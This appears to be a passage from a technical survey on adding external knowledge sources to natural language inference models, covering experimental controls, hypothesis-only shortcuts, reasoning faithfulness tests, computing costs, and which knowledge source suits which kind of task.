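For WordNet, some controls exist on NLI itself. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Li and Sethy, 2019) adds a fixed bonus to the attention between words that WordNet relates, as KIM does. Attention in these models runs in several parallel "heads", and the method gives each of five relations its own head so that the model can distinguish synonyms from opposites. It adds no trainable parameters, so model size cannot explain any accuracy gain.

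Adding the bonus only at test time did not help. A model trained with the bonus did worse on the Glockner set when the WordNet information changed at test time. These results suggest that the model had learned during training to use the relations.

Chen and colleagues trained KIM on 0.8% of SNLI and varied the share of WordNet relations it received. Accuracy was higher with more relations, and the gain became large once KIM had over half of them. The network stayed the same, so the gain is hard to explain except by the relations themselves. Assigning the same relations to randomly chosen word pairs would make the test stricter.

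Accuracy on the Glockner set needs careful interpretation because the labels are very uneven. Li and Sethy count 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs, so a system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%. That is higher than KIM's 83.5% and the 85.8% from a simple rule that looks up the changed word in WordNet. Since ESIM predicted "entailment" too often, any change that made it predict "contradiction" more often would have raised its score.

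KIM's results by category, unlike its overall score, show that it did more than shift generally towards answering "contradiction". It still labelled most of the synonym pairs as entailments, which such a shift alone would have prevented.

For COMET, the nearest equivalent is Paul and Frank's removal of inferences on abductive NLI, which lacked a system trained on random ones.

Papers also commonly cite larger gains on difficult test sets as evidence of better reasoning. *Incorporating External Knowledge to Enhance Tabular Reasoning* (2021) adds knowledge to an NLI system whose premises are tables. Its stronger method raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the ordinary test set and by 6.1 and 2.6 points on two adversarial sets. The paper takes the adversarial gains as a sign that the model "can now reason better". However, one of these gains is smaller than the gain on the ordinary set, and a harder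 set leaves more room for any kind of improvement.

### Right answers without the premise

A model can also score well on NLI without comparing the two sentences. The hypothesis alone gives no logical basis for a label, yet BERT trained only on the hypotheses gets 72% on SNLI, far more than guessing would. Crowdworkers who had to write a false statement about a photograph often wrote that someone was sleeping or that nobody was there, so certain words predict the label.

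Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, measured these words with a simple ratio:

p(label | word) = hypotheses with that word and label / all hypotheses with that word

In their SNLI sample, 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. They then gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, and had each model write a new set of hypotheses. BERT could label these from the hypothesis alone with 86–96% accuracy. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which it wrote more than 10,000 times. A basic classifier using only ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three datasets.

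Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a manual sample, slightly more than the 93% for SNLI. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may write more varied text, but anyone who trains or tests an entailment model on generated pairs should check for the same problem.

A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose SNLI pairs that were easy to label with a shortcut and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

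RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs correctly, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, on neutral pairs rewritten as entailments. A model that ignored the premise would have got nearly all of the rewritten pairs wrong, and a classifier that used only short word sequences scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score from the hypothesis alone is a warning sign. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

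Attestation bias gives large language models a second way to answer without the premise. A knowledge source can make either problem worse. For instance, the COMET model of Schuff and colleagues creates a separate vector for the hypothesis, and a classifier could learn that certain COMET phrases go with certain labels. One could check for this by giving a model the hypothesis and its background knowledge without the premise. If the knowledge raises accuracy as much in this test as it does on the full task, it is not helping to connect the premise and hypothesis.

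### Does the stated reasoning determine the answer?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before giving a label, but this text may be a poor guide to what produced the label. A model could cite the supplied fact even if the fact had no effect on its answer.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, tested this by introducing an error into a model's own reasoning, such as changing a minus sign to a plus, and measuring how often a previously correct answer changed. In their example, a model that had calculated 20 − 8 = 12 still answered 12 after the sum became 20 + 8.

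To make answers depend on the reasoning, they added a term to the training objective:

loss = task loss − λ · D(original answers, answers after the error)

D measures how far the error shifts the answer probabilities, and λ sets its weight. Training reduces the loss, so it rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning is wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

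| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 22.4 | 85.1 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 25.1 | 84.6 |
| Logical deduction (ProofWriter) | 19.8 | 82.3 |

Accuracy fell by about a point or less. The training rewards nearly the same thing that the test measures, so a large improvement is expected. On types of error not included in the training, the figure was 64–76%, which is better evidence of a general change. The main experiments used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, and ordinary training today may give different results.

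The NLI experiment by Chen, Hu and colleagues was an easier test than changing one step in the middle of the reasoning, because its models could repeat the conclusion of the reasoning they were given. This may explain why they nearly always followed reasoning written by another model, while the figures for ordinary fine-tuning were low. Neither experiment supplied outside knowledge, so neither shows whether a model would use it when reasoning.

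A model should not always follow the text it receives. If it is given the statement that people who have been shot usually grin, a changed label shows that it used the statement, but an unchanged label may mean that it recognised the statement as false. Akter and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing arithmetic and logic, which have clear rules for what follows from what. Commonsense statements don't have such rules, so researchers who test a model with false statements should also test it with true ones, on pairs that it otherwise gets wrong.

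There is also evidence that a model can have the right knowledge and fail to apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (August 2025) tested six large language models on NLI about clinical trials, with separate questions to check whether they knew the relevant facts. The problems covered four kinds of reasoning, including working out what caused an outcome and judging risk. The models generally knew the facts but still drew wrong conclusions, in fluent prose. Supplying the same facts again would probably correct few of these errors. The leading models have improved a great deal since the study.

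### Controls that a sound experiment needs

Each control in this table removes one explanation for a gain other than the knowledge itself.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model size and amount of computation with and without knowledge | a larger network, or more text to process before answering |
| Random knowledge in both training and testing | regularisation, and a general shift towards one label |
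| No access to the correct label when choosing or filtering knowledge | the choice of knowledge revealing the answer |
| Results by label and by type of reasoning | gains on some pairs hiding losses on others |
| Knowledge with the hypothesis but no premise | shortcuts in how the hypotheses are worded |

Most of these tests are easy to run on a prompted model. The model could label each NLI pair with no statement, with the statement generated for that pair, with a statement written for another pair, and with meaningless text of the same length. Borrowing the statement from a pair with the same label would also test whether a statement's style reveals the label. The premise and the wording of the instructions should stay the same throughout.

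Finding out which type of reasoning improved takes more data than finding out whether overall accuracy did. If two versions of a model disagree on 5% of pairs, detecting a half-point difference in accuracy at the usual significance level takes about 8,000 pairs. SNLI's test set is large enough for that, but splitting it into ten types of reasoning would leave about 1,000 pairs for each, and the smallest detectable difference would be around 1.4 points. Many of the gains from adding a knowledge source to a pretrained model are smaller than that.

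## What does each source cost, and which suits which task?

Many of the gains from added knowledge are too small to show which source is best, so a designer also has to consider how much computation each source needs to run, how easily someone can correct a wrong fact, and whether a user can find out where a fact came from. The computation needed differs far more between sources than accuracy does.

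### The cost of 10,000 pairs

Suppose that each sentence has three phrases and that a system queries COMET as Schuff and colleagues did, once for every phrase and relation:

3 phrases × 2 sentences × 15 relations = 90 generated phrases per pair

For 10,000 pairs, COMET has to generate 900,000 phrases. The next table compares this with the other sources, assuming the system handles one request at a time.

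| Source | Extra work for 10,000 pairs | Rough extra time |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1.12 million word-pair lookups | seconds |
| COMET | 900,000 generated phrases | 7.5 hours |
| Stored knowledge | none | none |
| Generated statement | 10,000 model calls | 1.9 hours |
| Retrieved text | 10,000 searches and longer inputs | 17 minutes |

The lookup figures assume a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, and the other times assume three tokens per COMET phrase and 25 per statement. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured about 27 milliseconds per generated token for Qwen3-8B on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. Five Wikipedia passages added about 0.1 seconds per question, including the search. For COMET, the table uses the 10 milliseconds per token that *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives for a model with a billion parameters.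 The original COMET is smaller, and processing many requests together would shorten all three times, so the figures only indicate the order of magnitude.

It is also easy to reduce the number of COMET queries. Phrases like "a man" recur constantly in image captions, so a system can store the output the first time and reuse it. Nguyen and Razniewski queried their models in advance for 10,926 subjects and 13 relations. That takes 142,038 queries, less than a sixth of the 900,000, and produces a table like ConceptNet. But the table only helps with phrases it contains, which probably include "dog" but not "is walking in the snow".

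Another option is to skip relations that don't suit the phrase. The *kogito* toolkit (Ismayilzada and Bosselut, 2022) can match noun phrases to relations about physical objects, and verb phrases to relations about people and events. If this left five relations per phrase, the total would fall to 300,000. The toolkit can also filter out inferences that are irrelevant to the original text, but this takes another model pass for each inference. The filter scored 75% F1 on 100 inferences judged by one expert.

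Retrieval time depends heavily on the setup. Dong and colleagues assumed an index held in graphics memory, where a search takes 27 milliseconds. *Predictive Prefetching* gives a usual range of 100–500 milliseconds, at which 10,000 searches would take 17 to 83 minutes. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) measured an extra 2.9 to 3.8 seconds per question.

Building the index also takes storage and computation. Singh and colleagues estimate that a collection of 20 billion tokens needs about 4 GB for the compressed vectors and up to 80 GB for the text. Encoding the collection took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining their largest model. A smaller collection may be enough, since storing only one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest improvement in perplexity on a typical benchmark.

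Generating statements is cheap. Jayaweera and colleagues spent under $150 on all their model calls. They produced about 40,000 statements (4,000 pairs, two models, five runs), so writing, using and judging each one cost less than 0.4 cents. In 2021, Liu and colleagues spent about $500 on GPT-3 calls and also used 200 hours of graphics-card time.

### The sources compared

An asterisk in this table marks a judgement. The other entries come from the studies named or from the cost example.

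| | Knowledge graph | COMET | Stored knowledge | Generated statement | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nguyen and Razniewski: ConceptNet matched 1.7% of a list of everyday facts | Same test: 3.7–7.3% | Wide but uneven* | No wider than the writer's stored knowledge* | Whatever the collection contains* |
| Precision | Same study: 93.6% typical | 66.6–72.6% typical | Hard to measure, as nobody can list the facts* | Liu and colleagues: 83% true, among statements that changed an answer | That of the collection* |
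| Relevance to the pair | Raman and colleagues: usefulness of 0.08–0.11 out of 1, in question answering | Paul and Frank: 20.5% relevant, 47.3% partly | Unknown, since the model selects it internally* | Fairly high, since the writer sees both sentences* | Yu and colleagues: a trained retriever found the matching explanation for 62–75% of questions |
| Computing cost, 10,000 pairs | Seconds* | 900,000 phrases | None | 10,000 calls | 10,000 searches |
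| Correction and updating | Edit a triple* | Bhatia and Shwartz: retraining, with 50 passes over the new cultural data | Singh and colleagues: expensive | Reject the statement, or retrain the writer* | Replace the document* |
| Traceability | To a triple, sometimes to its contributor* | To the model only* | Singh and colleagues: difficult | To a readable sentence with no origin* | To a passage and its author* |
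| Culture and language | Nguyen and Razniewski: 21 million statements in many languages | Bhatia and Shwartz: 1.9–2.3 out of 3 for cultural relevance in five countries | Bhatia and Shwartz: English models lean towards North America | Tonga and colleagues: 81–97% correct in English, for five countries | That of the collection* |

COMET's advantage in coverage is limited because it mostly attaches familiar objects to new subjects. *Commonsense Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Selection or Generation?* (2020) checked the output that Bosselut and colleagues had given to their raters and found that about 96% of the objects already appeared in the training graph. Most of the rest were close to an existing entry, as "know about current event" is to "learn about current event". These new pairings are still useful for entailment, where the missing link is often between two familiar things, but COMET will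 rarely supply an idea that its graph lacks.

Precomputing COMET's output also makes it easier to correct, because errors show up in simple counts. In one of Nguyen and Razniewski's collections, "sock drawer" was the third most common location, but it ranked 190th in ConceptNet. An editor can delete such entries from a table without retraining the model.

### When should a system add knowledge?

A source can correct some answers but make others wrong, so it may be best to use it only for some pairs. Dong and colleagues studied this choice in question answering by having Qwen3-8B answer about 2,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, with and without five retrieved passages. The passages came either from a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives percentages of all questions.

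| Passages from | Right without passages | Right with five | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pools | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |

A perfect chooser would be right whenever either answer was right. Its advantage over always or never retrieving, whichever is better, is therefore:

advantage = min(share corrected, share spoiled)

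Even perfect decisions about when to retrieve would add only 3.7 points with the small pools, so the system might as well always retrieve from them. With Wikipedia, such decisions could add 13.2 points.

Generated statements in NLI look more like the Wikipedia case. Jayaweera and colleagues report gpt-oss's accuracy for each label on SNLI. Judging by those accuracies, the statements must have corrected the model's answers on at least 9% of all pairs and made correct answers wrong on at least 7%. Choosing perfectly when to use the statements would therefore gain at least seven points over using every statement. Their selective version gained about six, but its judge had seen the correct labels.

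A deployed system needs some other signal for deciding when to retrieve. Dong and colleagues used the model's confidence in the answer it gave without passages, measured as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. With a limit of two passages per question on average, retrieving only when confidence was low scored 5.1 points higher on the Wikipedia version of TriviaQA than the best policy that did not depend on the question. The system skipped the search for 61% of questions. Confidence predicted fairly well whether a first passage would help, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether five passages would be better than one.

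Measuring confidence also takes time, because the model has to answer once before it can decide. Choosing saves time only if

share skipped > time without knowledge / time with knowledge

With one Wikipedia passage, choosing added 107 milliseconds per question and each skip saved 132, so the system had to skip 81% of questions to save any time. When Dong and colleagues counted the added time, choosing was worthwhile in only three of their seven settings.

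Answering first and generating statements only for some pairs saves time more easily in NLI, because a label is much shorter than a statement. If a label takes two tokens and a statement 25, the times in the cost example give 54 milliseconds for the first answer and 729 for a statement and a second answer. Skipping the statement for 8% of pairs would then make up for the time spent on first answers. A model that reasons at length before its first answer would lose this advantage.

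*Retrieval as a Decision*, by Wang and colleagues, tests a method that decides whether to retrieve after the model has drafted only 20 tokens. At each token, the method compares the scores of the model's top two choices and treats a small gap as doubt. On three sets of factual questions, always retrieving made Qwen2.5-7B 1.4 to 5.4 points less accurate than never retrieving, and the selective method beat both. Retrieval can't explain all of the improvement, because one variant gained a full point on TriviaQA while searching for only 0.6% of the questions.

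Nobody seems to have tested these signals on entailment pairs, where they may be unreliable. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still answer "neutral" with high confidence, as it easily could for the grin pair, and the system would then skip the pair. Attestation bias could also make the model confident in a wrong "entailment" answer.

An alternative is to train a classifier to recognise pairs that need knowledge. Its labels could follow the guidelines that Schuff and colleagues gave their two annotators. A pair needs little knowledge if it can be judged from matching words, a synonym, or obviously unrelated activities, such as firefighters climbing a ladder in one sentence and eating lunch in the other. It needs more if the premise describes a night game of soccer and the hypothesis says the sun was shining. But the annotators agreed on only 72% of pairs, so their judgments would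 make noisy training labels. It is probably better to label each pair by whether knowledge corrected the model's answer, as SalKG did for question answering.

Combining all the sources by vote doesn't avoid the problem, since Schuff and colleagues' ensembles did no better on the stress tests than their best single model. It is more informative to run a small trial, as Dong and colleagues suggest, by labelling about 400 examples and comparing the system's answers with and without the added text. The system can always use the text if it makes few right answers wrong, and can do without it if it corrects few wrong ones.

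### A small classifier with little labelled data

WordNet is a good choice for a classifier that has to run on modest hardware, because lookups take almost no computation. KIM gained ten points from WordNet when trained on about 4,000 pairs. However, KIM had no pretrained language model, and BERT already encodes most of the same word relations. If the hardware can run a small pretrained model, that is probably the better first step, with WordNet as an addition to test.

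COMET is a poor choice here. It would require 90 generations per pair, possibly from a model larger than the classifier. A precomputed table would avoid most of that computation, but a classifier trained on few examples would have little chance to learn which of COMET's statements to ignore.

Testing on the Glockner set would reveal a bad choice if the designer checks the results for each category separately, because a model can raise its overall score just by predicting "contradiction" more often.

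### A large general model on everyday text

It is best to try a large model with only its stored knowledge first, because adding a separate source can push it away from correct "neutral" answers. The next thing to try is letting it reason before answering, which slows some models much more than others. In *How to Discover Knowledge for FutureG* (2026), a study of questions about telecommunications standards, step-by-step prompts made Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 five to ten times slower, but Qwen 3.0, which reasons by default, only about 8% slower.

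Generated statements are worth testing if the model still misses entailments and contradictions. Open web search is less promising, since it hardly helped on HellaSwag, the benchmark closest to everyday scenes. For users outside North America, local raters should check a sample of the output, because a general accuracy score won't show whether the model's assumptions fit those users' culture.

Two tests would reveal a poor choice of source. The model's accuracy on the neutral pairs of SNLI and ANLI shows whether the added statements are making it infer too much. The random premise task shows whether the model is answering from memory, which matters most if the text names real people or companies.

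### A specialised field where each fact must be traceable

In medicine, law or engineering, a user may need to see the source of every fact, which favours retrieval from a collection that experts maintain. The system can show the retrieved passage beside its answer, and an editor can replace an outdated document. Retrieval takes extra time, but this may hardly matter with a reasoning model. Qwen 3.0 took an average of 26.0 seconds on the telecommunications questions without retrieved text and 29.0 seconds with it, not counting the search.

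If the documents are short enough, the system can put all of them in the prompt instead. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compared this with retrieval on 324 paired runs. Answers took 4.7 seconds on average with the full documents and 5.1 and 5.4 seconds with two kinds of retrieval, but the difference was not statistically significant. Including the full documents uses many more tokens, which usually costs more, and makes it harder to tell which sentence the model relied on.

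A knowledge graph suits fields with a fixed vocabulary, such as drug names and their ingredients. In *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that structured sources have clearer meaning and allow more precise retrieval, but warn that converting them to text can lose information. They rate methods that add triples to a prompt as more efficient than most methods in which the model explores the graph step by step. Step-by-step methods tend to be more accurate, so they may be worth the extra time when an answer depends on several linked facts.

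Citing a source doesn't prove that the model used it. On BioASQ, models kept most of their above-chance performance after researchers deleted the evidence, so a model may not have used the passage it cites. A suitable test set would contain each pair three times: with the original passage, with no passage, and with a passage altered to reverse the answer. A system that gives the same label all three times is relying on stored knowledge, even if the label is correct and the citation is genuine.
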